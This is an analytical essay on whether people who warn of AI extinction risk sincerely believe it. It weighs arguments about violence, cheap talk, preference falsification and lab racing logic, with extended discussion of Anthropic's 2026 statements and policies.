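His own case may involve both temperament and half-belief. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. Together these imply that, if such systems did exist, he would put the chance of disaster at only about 8 per cent. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate. He allows that new evidence may have justified some of the change, but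 he suspects that the original estimate was simply wrong. If so, temperament explains why he didn't feel the 5 per cent risk, and half-belief helps explain why he gave that estimate.

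## When a principled objection explains the gap

The engineer who keeps putting off her donation to safety research thinks she ought to make it. But if a friend asked why she had never attacked anyone over AI, she would say that it was wrong. Because her objection would be one of principle, no reminder or simpler form would bring her any closer to doing it.

The harshest version of the argument from conduct ignores principled objections. Critics say that anyone who truly expected human extinction would turn to violence to stop it, so the people who warn about AI can't really expect it, because they are peaceful. Zvi Mowshowitz collects examples from social media in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One writer mocks people who say AI will kill your children but condemn violence to prevent it, and tells them to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet. Another calls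 them cowards who believe in nothing.

The argument is somewhat persuasive because almost any crime looks small next to eight billion deaths. Some people use the same first step to argue that the belief must be false, or that nobody should be allowed to state it. But whether AI can kill everyone depends on what AI can do, not on how a frightened person might react.

### What the argument takes for granted

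The critic needs at least three more premises to get from a belief in extinction to violence. Violence must make extinction less likely, it must not provoke a reaction that undoes the gain, and the believer must think it permissible or not care whether it is. A person who rejects any of these premises will normally stay peaceful, whether she puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

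Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) is mostly an attack on the first premise. He argues that a ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, because a machine built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world, and that stopping one person or one company achieves almost nothing. If Demis Hassabis decided the work was too dangerous and tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies, and Nvidia would sell its chips to somebody else. Stopping a coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air a century later, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5 per cent of AI research wouldn't save 5 per cent of humanity, because everybody would still die, slightly later.

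Greater certainty doesn't change this. Yudkowsky asks how sure a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before it made sense to start killing puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One reader thought the example too easy, since someone tempted by violence would pick a target with some connection to the danger, and suggested a father who attacks smokers to keep his daughter's cancer from coming back. That is a closer comparison, but attacking smokers still wouldn't help the daughter.

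Another reader objected that closing one leading laboratory might gain months to pass laws, so local campaigns were worth more than Yudkowsky allowed. Somebody answered that local efforts differ, and that political violence makes it harder to build the coalitions a worldwide agreement needs. The dispute is over the second premise, and *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives several reasons to doubt that premise. Companies might start treating employees who raise concerns as security threats. Hospitals and emergency services rely on the same data centres as AI companies, so damage to one could kill people. Opponents could also stage an attack, blame it on safety campaigners and use it to justify a crackdown.

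If violence would backfire, a stronger fear of extinction is a reason for more restraint. In the condition $\Delta p \times V > C$, an act that makes the catastrophe more likely has a negative $\Delta p$, so raising $V$, the value of avoiding the catastrophe, makes the left-hand side more negative. A critic who says the stakes are too high for scruples is assuming that $\Delta p$ is positive, which is the point in dispute.

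It is less clear whether the evidence shows that violence backfires. Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police, but he gives no figures. A reader who had reviewed the research was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest works and 80 per cent confident that violent protest doesn't, but only 40 per cent confident that it backfires. Others replied that successful violent groups tend to hide or justify what they did, and that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. These doubts about the history are fair, but they matter less for judging sincerity, because the critic has to show that the believer *thinks* violence would work, and the believer may think otherwise even if the research is poor.

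Yudkowsky compares people who fear AI with people who feared nuclear war after 1945. Many believed that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them and their own families would die. They didn't attack the owners of uranium-mining companies to prove how worried they were. Such attacks would have left every country with the same reasons to want a bomb. Instead they built a coalition, and then an international system against proliferation in which the United States and the Soviet Union both cooperated.

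The comparison is useful as a base rate, since many people feared nuclear war and almost none of them turned to violence over it. The comparison gives weaker grounds for hoping that peaceful methods will work for AI because, as one reader pointed out, the powers agreed to their first limits on nuclear weapons only after they had used the bomb and nearly gone to war over Cuba.

### When "it wouldn't work" is the only reason

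Critics reply that a person who refuses violence only because it would fail has no principle against it, and would presumably change his mind if it started to work. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes says that Yudkowsky's only logical reason for avoiding smaller acts of violence is that they are less effective, and that his views therefore justify violence of any kind.

The first half of this is correct, since a man who leaves a bank alone because it has a good alarm isn't honest. But the rejoinder doesn't help the argument from conduct, because believing that violence is futile is enough to explain why someone who expects extinction stays peaceful. It also contradicts the original charge that Yudkowsky doesn't expect extinction, because the critic now suspects him of expecting it so firmly that he would kill to prevent it if killing worked.

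Yudkowsky has a moral objection, which he published long before this dispute in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). When people asked him whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he denied having said that it would be and, according to a commenter on his 2026 essay, referred them to the 2008 essay.

The 2008 essay starts from the idea that evolution has shaped people to misjudge certain acts. Revolutionaries sincerely think they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then power corrupts them, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". Someone who knows he has this flaw can't trust his own conviction that a murder would save lives, since the flaw would produce the same conviction. For the tribe's own sake, he should therefore follow the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe."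 Yudkowsky's similar rule against cheating to seize power applies even when seizing power would benefit the tribe. He thought it might be unwise to forbid this only when it "seems" to benefit the tribe, because people would answer that in their case the benefit was real.

Yudkowsky then imagines a philosopher who stipulates that pushing one innocent person in front of a train will certainly save five. He thinks it would be a dodge to reply that no one could be that certain, because circumstances can force such choices on people. He also says that he doesn't regard moral prohibitions as right regardless of the consequences. He thinks people should keep them because those who make exceptions do terrible things, and he describes this as reasoning about consequences "one meta-level up".

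For predicting what he will do, a rule with that justification would count as a principle if he keeps it even when his own calculation favours breaking it, as the essay recommends.

A critic can still ask whether the rule holds no matter how high the stakes are. Yudkowsky doesn't name a point at which it stops applying, though he notes that every legal system accepts some risk of jailing innocent people so that it can catch the guilty.

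Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence by treaty and, if diplomacy fails, to destroy illegal data centres with conventional weapons. Some critics call this a disguised incitement to violence. He answers that people can learn what a law forbids and avoid the penalty, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger who has decided to attack them. This distinction depends on having a reasonably good state. A Russian reader of his essay found it unintuitive, and realised the next day that he was used to laws written so that everybody breaks them. But the distinction is real, and an observer can use it to predict that Yudkowsky will lobby for strict laws and oppose private attacks.

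Mowshowitz holds that violence is immoral and would be even if it were effective. He thinks people dwell on its ineffectiveness because their listeners might not know about it, while nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong. He finds it absurd to treat someone as a would-be killer for not volunteering that they would also condemn violence that worked.

The two reasons are also connected. The blogger nablatheta argues in *Terrorism is bad actually* that civilisation rests on people settling conflicts with words, and that terrorism fails largely because the public punishes it to uphold that idea. If so, someone who says "it wouldn't work" is partly describing the effect of other people's moral objections.

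### Why violence is poor evidence of belief

In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), a 20-year-old man denied attempted murder and other charges, and his lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis.

The critics' test treats violence as proof that a person believes what he says, and peacefulness as proof that he doesn't. Both inferences are bad. People become violent because they are ill, enraged, eager for fame or fond of violence, and any of them may also adopt a cause. Somebody might attack an AI executive after losing a job, without having any opinion about extinction. Mowshowitz predicts that over several years, most violence connected with worries about AI will have nothing to do with extinction.

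Even when an attacker believes in the danger, the attack is a poor measure of how strongly he believes in it. A reckless man who thinks catastrophe is 10 per cent likely may be more likely to turn violent than a gentle woman who thinks it is 90 per cent likely. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that an attacker might intend the attack to signal conviction, then noted that the public could just as well take it as a sign of insanity. The attacker's willingness to go to prison shows that he was strongly motivated, but not what motivated him.

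Treating violence as proof of sincerity is also dangerous because it suggests to people desperate to be heard that violence would make others believe them. Those most likely to act on this may be young or unwell. A critic who writes "if you meant it, you'd do something" to thousands of strangers is probably trying to win an argument, but he can't know whether any of his readers are vulnerable in this way.

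Yudkowsky warns young readers about such taunts. He argues that if the taunters thought violence would slow AI down, they would be afraid of provoking it, so their eagerness shows that they expect it to help their own side. This argument also infers belief from conduct, which can have other explanations. Some of the taunters may never have imagined that anyone would act on what they wrote. Tone is also easy to misread online. According to one reader, a post that Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay, but another reader had taken it seriously and lost respect for its author.

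### The same charge in the abortion debate

Opponents of abortion have faced this charge for decades. Many believe that an embryo has the same moral status as an adult from conception, which would make abortion killing on an enormous scale. A few people have bombed clinics and, as *You can't trust violence* notes, justified it as preventing the murder of unborn children. The vast majority have not, and it would be strange to conclude that only the bombers were sincere.

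Philosophers have paid more attention to a less obvious gap, which concerns natural embryo loss. A large share of embryos die naturally, often before the woman knows she is pregnant. In "The Scourge" (2008), Toby Ord argued that if embryos have full moral status, this loss is one of the greatest problems of our time and we must do almost everything in our power to prevent it. He thought people who believe embryos have that status could avoid this conclusion only by giving up the belief.

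Estimates of embryo loss are uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* lists published estimates of total loss from fertilisation to birth that range from 46 to 90 per cent, and finds some of them implausible. If 90 per cent of embryos died, a couple would have at most a 10 per cent chance per cycle of conceiving a child who would be born, even if fertilisation occurred in every cycle. But about 130 million babies are born each year, so even the lowest estimate, 46 per cent, would mean roughly 110 million dead embryos a year, nearly twice the number of people who die each year after birth.

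Some writers use the same numbers to make a weaker argument. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* quotes an ethics committee of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which in 1983 found it unconvincing to claim absolute inviolability for an organism that so often dies naturally. But for most of history children died nearly as often, and their deaths don't show that they had little moral status.

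Ord's argument concerns what follows from believing that embryos are people. Others use it to argue that those who profess this belief can't really hold it, because they do little about miscarriage. Nicholas Colgrove, Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger call these inconsistency arguments. The critic specifies what a consistent opponent of abortion would do, asserts that opponents don't do it, and concludes that they are inconsistent. Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger reply that the critic considers one belief and one action in isolation. An opponent of abortion may also believe that killing is worse than failing to save, or that doctors can do little about most miscarriages. The opponent might also support pregnant women or adopt a child instead of doing what the critic specified.

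Calum Miller (2023), in *The Scourges*, develops two of these beliefs. He makes a claim about efficacy, that people can do something morally significant about far fewer miscarriages than earlier papers assumed, and he describes work already under way on those. He also defends a principle, that the norms against ending a life differ from the norms about failing to save one, which could justify putting opposition to abortion first.

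William Simkulet replied to Colgrove and his colleagues that the apparent inconsistency does undermine opposition to abortion. He pointed to opponents' relative silence about miscarriage and about embryos left over from fertility treatment. This silence is the hardest part to explain, because the difference between killing and letting die can account for why someone campaigns against abortion first, but not for why he seldom mentions the other deaths. If an untreatable disease killed 110 million two-year-olds a year, people who think killing is worse than letting die would still be horrified, and would demand research until a treatment existed.

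Part of the answer may be that many opponents are less sure about early embryos than their slogans suggest. *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* interprets the pro-life view this way, and gives reasons for doubt besides the high natural loss. For instance, an early embryo can split into two, and two can fuse into one, so it is hard to say that an early embryo is already an individual person. Uncertainty is enough to forbid killing, just as a hunter shouldn't shoot into a bush if there is a 10 per cent chance that a man is behind it. But a 10 per cent credence that embryos are people still implies 11 million expected deaths a year, so uncertainty reduces the demand to save them without removing it. To explain the gap, it has to be combined with Miller's point that no one can prevent most of the deaths.

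The debate carries over to AI fairly well. A principle against killing fully explains why someone who expects extinction doesn't attack anybody. It doesn't explain why someone who says the risk is 40 per cent never gives money, writes to a politician or brings the subject up, so the critic has a better case there. Colgrove and his colleagues also warn that critics may not like the result if an inconsistency argument succeeds, because the believer can become consistent either by dropping the belief, as the critic hopes, or by keeping it and acting on it much more drastically.

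### Refusing to lie, to profit or to build

People who warn of a catastrophe may refuse to lie about it. A scientist who puts the risk at 20 per cent might think the government would act only if she said 90. If she says 20 anyway, she gives up what she believes is an effective way to save lives. Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Most readers think Kant was wrong about the ethics, but they don't take his argument as evidence that he doubted the murderer's intentions.

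People who expect a catastrophe may also refuse to make money from it. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, but dropped it almost at once when senators objected to people profiting from terrorism and assassination. The senators plainly believed that terrorist attacks happened. Similarly, someone who expects AI companies to boom before they kill everyone could buy their shares and spend the gains before then, but decline because he doesn't want to own part of what he fears.

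Others refuse to build the dangerous thing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up the attempt, and the project went on without him. Yudkowsky notes that AI researchers justify keeping their salaries by saying that others would take their place, which he thinks is true "whether or not you consider it an excuse." A person who cares only about results could use the same fact to justify both staying in the job and refraining from violence. Someone who resigns while expecting to be replaced within a month is probably acting on principle or wants to be free to speak.

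### What a principle predicts

Anybody can claim a principle after a critic has asked an awkward question, but an observer can check whether the person also applies it to other causes, as a sincere principle should require. Many people online cheered the 2024 murder of the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. If one of them now says that she could never support violence over AI because violence is always wrong, that principle isn't what restrains her. She may still believe that AI is dangerous but reject violence because she thinks it would fail.

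The observer has to state the principle accurately before applying this test. Yudkowsky's support for lawful force would look like hypocrisy in a pacifist, but it is consistent with what he says. Campaign groups also differ in what they rule out. According to *You can't trust violence*, Stop AI counts damage to property as violence, and Pause AI rejects illegal acts of any kind. An activist who illegally blocked a doorway without breaking anything would therefore violate Pause AI's rule but not Stop AI's rule against violence.

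A principle is also more convincing if the person held it before it became useful in the dispute. Yudkowsky published his essay on ends and means on 14 October 2008, according to a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. That was more than fourteen years before his 2023 article in TIME magazine prompted many critics to say that a sincere believer would be violent. The essay discusses murder, theft and seizing power in general terms. He was already worried about AI when he wrote it, so the essay isn't wholly independent of the subject, but he can't have invented the rule to answer a challenge that came later.

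Sacrifice is harder to use as a test here, because most people give up nothing by refusing violence. They have no wish to commit it, and it would put them in prison. Peaceful campaigners do face a little ridicule, and one writer whom Mowshowitz quotes would rather look like a dangerous radical than "a feckless and insincere grifter". Refusing to lie is a better test, because a lie is often safe and profitable. If a researcher tells a donor that the risk is 5 per cent, knowing that 50 would have brought in the grant, she has shown that her objection to lying holds even when she loses money by it.

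Finally, a principle rules out only some acts, so a believer held back only by principle should make full use of the acts she thinks permissible. American conscientious objectors in the Second World War were told, much as peaceful AI campaigners are, that they couldn't think Hitler so terrible if they wouldn't fight him. In November 1944, 36 volunteers from among them entered an experiment at the University of Minnesota in which researchers roughly halved their food for six months, to learn how to treat starving civilians after the war. Few people do as much for any cause, and an observer shouldn't expect it of the engineer. But if she has turned down a safety job at the same pay, ignored a petition she agrees with and given nothing, her objection to violence doesn't explain those choices.

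## When strategic calculation explains the gap

The engineer who turned down the safety job and ignored the petition may have acted strategically. Perhaps she expects to do more good by rising to a post from which she could hold back a dangerous system, and thinks her managers would never promote someone who talked openly about extinction. If so, she is choosing her words and her career for their effect, and an observer who doesn't know what effect she wants can learn little from either about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

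Strategic calculation doesn't always make a person insincere. Someone misstates his credence if he thinks the risk is 40 per cent but says 10 to seem sensible, or thinks it is 10 but says 40 to attract donors. But strategy can also affect only a person's conduct, as when he thinks the risk is 25 per cent, says so, and helps to build the machine because he believes others will build it anyway.

### How much cheap talk can convey

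Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty, doesn't commit the speaker to anything and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the two want slightly different things.

Suppose only an expert knows the risk from a technology, and everyone else thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The government wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk, so a risk of 40 per cent calls for a strictness of 40. The expert wants rules 10 points stricter. If the government believed his figures, he would add 10 to each. The government would expect this and subtract 10, so he would add 20, and soon the government would learn nothing from exact figures.

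He can still tell the government whether the risk is low or high. Let $a$ be the risk at which he doesn't mind which of the two he says. On hearing "low", the government assumes a risk halfway between 0 and $a$, and on hearing "high", one halfway between $a$ and 100. At the boundary he wants a strictness of $a + 10$, and he is indifferent only if that lies midway between the government's two responses:

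$$a + 10 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{a + 100}{2}\right),$$

which gives $a = 30$. He says "low" below 30 per cent and "high" above it, and the government sets its rules at 15 or 65. If he wanted rules 25 points stricter, the boundary would fall to zero. He would then say "high" whatever he knew, and nobody would learn anything.

The model makes the harsh assumption that the expert doesn't mind lying and will never need to be believed again. But it supports critics who say that a precise figure from someone with a stake in our reaction is less informative than it seems. It doesn't support their usual further conclusion that the speaker believes nothing of the kind, because in the model an expert who says "high" to get strict rules does think the risk is above 30 per cent.

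It also matters whether the expert's stake favors stricter or looser rules. If he wanted rules 10 points looser, the boundary would be 70, and a warning from him would be much more alarming. Much of the argument over AI companies is about whether they resemble this expert or the one who wants stricter rules.

### Saying less than one believes

If officials stop listening to anyone who puts the risk above 20 per cent, people who think it is 20, 50 or 90 will all say 20. The economist Timur Kuran studied pressures like this in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of what others would think, and "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one believes for the same reason.

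Falsification can hide a belief that nearly everyone shares. Suppose ten researchers all fear a catastrophe but differ in how many others must speak before they will. The first will speak regardless, the second once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second researcher were slightly more timid and waited for two others, only the first would speak, and an observer would conclude that the other nine aren't worried. Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

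Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off the dispute over whether AI researchers mean what they say. He accused the field's leaders of understating their fears. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, soon agreed publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Their responses look a little like Kuran's second and third researchers speaking up after the first, although both men may have been just as open before.

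Coxon's claim about private talk is hearsay. He named no executive and had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune (2026) reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and asked for specific instances of negligence. Her request is fair if he is accusing the companies of carelessness, but it is less clear what document would prove that somebody is afraid. He did give some details. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told WIRED his colleagues at Anthropic talked of "endgame" and "crunch time", and that he was quoting them literally.

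Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic believe in the danger, which isn't quite the same as confirming that executives are franker in private. The reporters at Axios come closer, since they had talked for months to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly spooked. But employees know they have an audience when they talk to reporters, or even to colleagues. At a company that prides itself on taking the risk seriously, a junior researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent might keep that to himself, which would be knowledge falsification in the other direction.

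Hubinger's reply also shows that a senior employee could give a frightening estimate under his own name, though he qualified it by saying that current models pose no threat of extinction. "More than 10 per cent" would be true whether he thought the figure was 11 or 90 per cent, so people who want to understate their estimate without lying can use the same wording.

A better way to detect understatement is to ask people anonymously, when they gain nothing by sounding sensible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Amodei's public estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe is no lower than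 either, so he doesn't appear to be understating the risk to match his field. But the survey is four years old and covered few executives. An anonymous poll of the companies' staff, broken down by seniority, could test Marks's claim directly.

### Saying more than one believes

A more common suspicion is that the warnings are marketing. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics think talk of a threat to humanity makes the product sound all-powerful. Some sceptics also think the companies want rules that only they could afford to follow. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by an Anthropic customer, makes the case in most detail.

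Part of the case is timing. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for the industry to slow down, ten days before Anthropic released a new model. His sequel appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The blogger admits he can't prove anyone planned this, but he thinks it is obvious from the dates.

The essay's timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because such coincidences would often happen anyway. According to the blogger's dates, between 1 September and 30 November Anthropic released models on two days, published its prospectus on another and listed its shares on a fourth. Of the 91 days in that period, 70 fall within eleven days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a three in four chance of looking suspicious.

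The blogger also notes that Anthropic described the same decision differently to different audiences. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and the essay a month later presented it to the public as responsible leadership. But the two accounts agree on the facts. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a speaker whom neither of two listeners would believe in private may be credible when he addresses both at once, because a lie that pleased one would hurt him with the other. A false statement in a prospectus also carries legal risk, which is why even the blogger believes that Anthropic delayed something.

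His best evidence is a leaked draft bill. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting it in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model, and only if it feared imminent harm involving more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks after the report, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed. In the meantime, one of Anthropic's policy staff had promised to revise the part about state rules, so the company may have changed its mind in response to criticism.

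The draft is a good reason to discount Anthropic's public statements about the rules it wants, but it is weak evidence that the company invented the danger. An executive who feared extinction and thought his own company the most careful would also try to get a law that his company could accept.

Some of the people concerned were worried about AI long before they had anything to sell, which fits badly with the claim that the fear is a sales pitch. Goedecke traces the ideas back two decades, and Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he founded a company. The blogger sees the long record as the same pitch repeated since 2019, when OpenAI called a language model too dangerous to release in full. But someone who sincerely believed in the danger all along would have left the same record, and its early years are hard to explain as an attempt to raise a share price.

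The warnings are also odd as advertisements. A good advertisement would describe a product that is powerful and under control, but Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. The writer Cal Newport replied with a post called *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which a company hoping to profit from regulation wouldn't want. And if the fear were only for show, employees should seem less worried in private, but the reports of private talk describe them as more worried.

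Mark Zuckerberg's example also counts slightly against the theory. If fear sold AI, Meta could use it too. Yet according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its own model. A company that is trying to catch up has reason to oppose a slowdown, so his calm may serve Meta's interests as much as alarm would serve Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed a July letter asking the American government to help build the means of slowing AI. Zhao and Zuckerberg both benefit if Meta does well, so they more likely differ because of what they believe.

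A chief executive can think the risk is 15 per cent and still choose to say so when it is to his advantage. To show that he overstates the risk, a critic would need evidence that he believes in a lower figure, such as a message telling a colleague that the extinction talk is silly. Such documents can leak, as the draft bill did, but the blogger doesn't produce one.

### Building it because others will

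The racing argument is supposed to explain why someone who believes in the danger would add to it. Suppose the head of a company thinks his rivals are careless, and that there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if only they build advanced AI. If he builds it too, he expects his safety methods to spread and the risk to fall to 22 per cent. He thinks the risk would be 5 per cent under a binding agreement that covered everyone.

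If no agreement is available, joining cuts the risk by 3 points, which for eight billion people is 240 million expected deaths avoided. So joining is consistent with his belief, and even required by it if he cares about other people. Backing the agreement is also consistent with his belief, since that would cut the risk by another 17 points. Given these numbers, he should both build AI and ask governments to restrain everyone who builds it, though people sometimes call this hypocrisy.

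However, his arrival may make the agreement less likely, because one more competitor makes everybody hurry. The table shows the overall risk under three assumptions.

| | No chance of an agreement | 20% chance whether or not he joins | 20% chance if he stays out, 5% if he joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays out | 25% | 21% | 21% |
| He joins | 22% | 18.6% | 21.2% |

In the last column, joining does slight harm even though he is as careful a builder as before. A founder who defends himself only by pointing to his safety work therefore leaves out part of the calculation.

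Amodei (2026) gives the fullest public version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that a company which built AI carefully, published its methods and led others to copy them could leave the world safer than if the company didn't exist. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, which could raise the risk. In effect, he is claiming that the risk is lower with Anthropic than without it. His estimate of 10 to 25 per cent doesn't settle this, because it covers only how he expects things to turn out. A critic would also need his estimates for a world without Anthropic and for a world with an agreement.

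Wishful thinking can most easily distort the estimate for the rivals. Someone who wants to build AI can justify it by thinking better of themselves or worse of everyone else. Coxon, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing ahead. If the leaders of several companies each believe that the others are more reckless than they are, at least one of them is wrong, though all of them may be sincere.

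For someone with these beliefs, the agreement is worth almost six times as much as joining, so an observer should check whether he works toward it. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test in If Anyone Builds It. They say that AI researchers who now cite China as their reason for building AI didn't give that reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who truly dreaded both outcomes would at least have raised the idea of a treaty.

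By that standard the record improved in 2026. The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at launch, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders among the signatories. The letter said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. That is close to what the racing case predicts. But signing required little sacrifice, and as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asked for preparations and did not call for slowing down now.

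In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that they accept independent evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that governments then seek terms with authoritarian countries. He still opposes a full pause, and the simple racing case doesn't explain why, because it leaves out the benefits of AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he thinks a slowdown of a year or two would remove most of the danger, he can consistently support one that long and oppose a longer one.

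He also says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. This may be true, but someone who wanted to keep building would have said the same in 2023, and his essay can't show whether he was moved by this argument or by the wish to keep building.

### Accepting the risk for oneself

Suppose the company head thinks his entry would raise the risk from 25 to 26 per cent. By his own figures, he would add 80 million expected deaths, so he cannot be joining out of concern for humanity's survival, though he may still believe every number he gives.

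The extra danger raises his own chance of dying by one percentage point, which comes to $100,000 at the value American agencies put on a life. A selfish man would take the job if it paid him more than that, and would truthfully say he thinks there is a 26 per cent chance of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who reasons that the world's odds will be about the same without him, so he might as well have the salary. They think such explanations are somewhat overdone, but report that some people at AI companies talk like this.

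A longer life could tempt him more than money. Say he is 60, expects to live another 25 years without advanced AI, and thinks he would live another 150 if it went well. If years of life are all he cares about, he should accept any risk below 83 per cent, since

$$(1 - 0.83) \times 150 \approx 25.$$

That compares building AI now with never building it. The result is very different if an agreement would only delay it. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk from 22 to 5 per cent. Even this man should want the delay, unless his chance of dying during those two years is about 18 per cent or higher. Selfishness is therefore a good explanation for joining the race but a poor one for a healthy person fighting a short, universal slowdown. The exception is someone who wants to win the race and expects to lose his lead during the delay.

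Musk's remark that he would rather be a participant than a spectator is an example of strategic calculation, at least if we take him at his word. He said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", which implies that staying out would make no difference. He said he thought AI would most likely turn out well, but didn't claim that his company would make it safer. He may have had better reasons that he didn't mention, but the ones he gave are about what he wants to experience. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead. Holding back releases would let companies keep developing AI.

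A few people in the field don't count extinction as a great loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, asked an audience to consider whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed us all and humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. If someone with this view builds AI, we can't infer from their conduct how likely they think extinction is, because they aren't trying hard to avoid it.

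### What strategy predicts

A strategist says what will work on each listener, so his statements should vary with his audience. Temperament would instead make the engineer quiet with everyone, and a principle against lying would make her give everyone the same figure. Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay differ by audience, and so do executives' press interviews and private conversations, if Coxon is right. The observer should compare statements on the same question, because people also speak differently to different listeners for innocent reasons. A doctor, for example, uses different words with a patient than with a colleague, but she should give both the same odds.

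His conduct should change when the incentives change, even without news about the danger. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy follows from the racing case, in which a careful company that stops alone raises the risk from 22 back to 25 per cent. But the same reasoning was available when the company made its pledge in 2023. Either it had expected less competition or more help from governments, or it had made a promise that sounded good and would require nothing of it for years. The change was strategic on any of these readings, and we can't tell from it which is right.

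Then in November the company slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is about half of it. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, as the Tech Trenches blogger objects. Staff can at least see some of the other changes. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News.

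Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next, though Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who takes the danger very seriously, finds the offer hopeless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If he is right about the danger, the wait is much too short. But its length is weaker evidence about Amodei's sincerity, because someone who sincerely feared the danger but was racing competitors would also do less alone than he asked everyone to do together.

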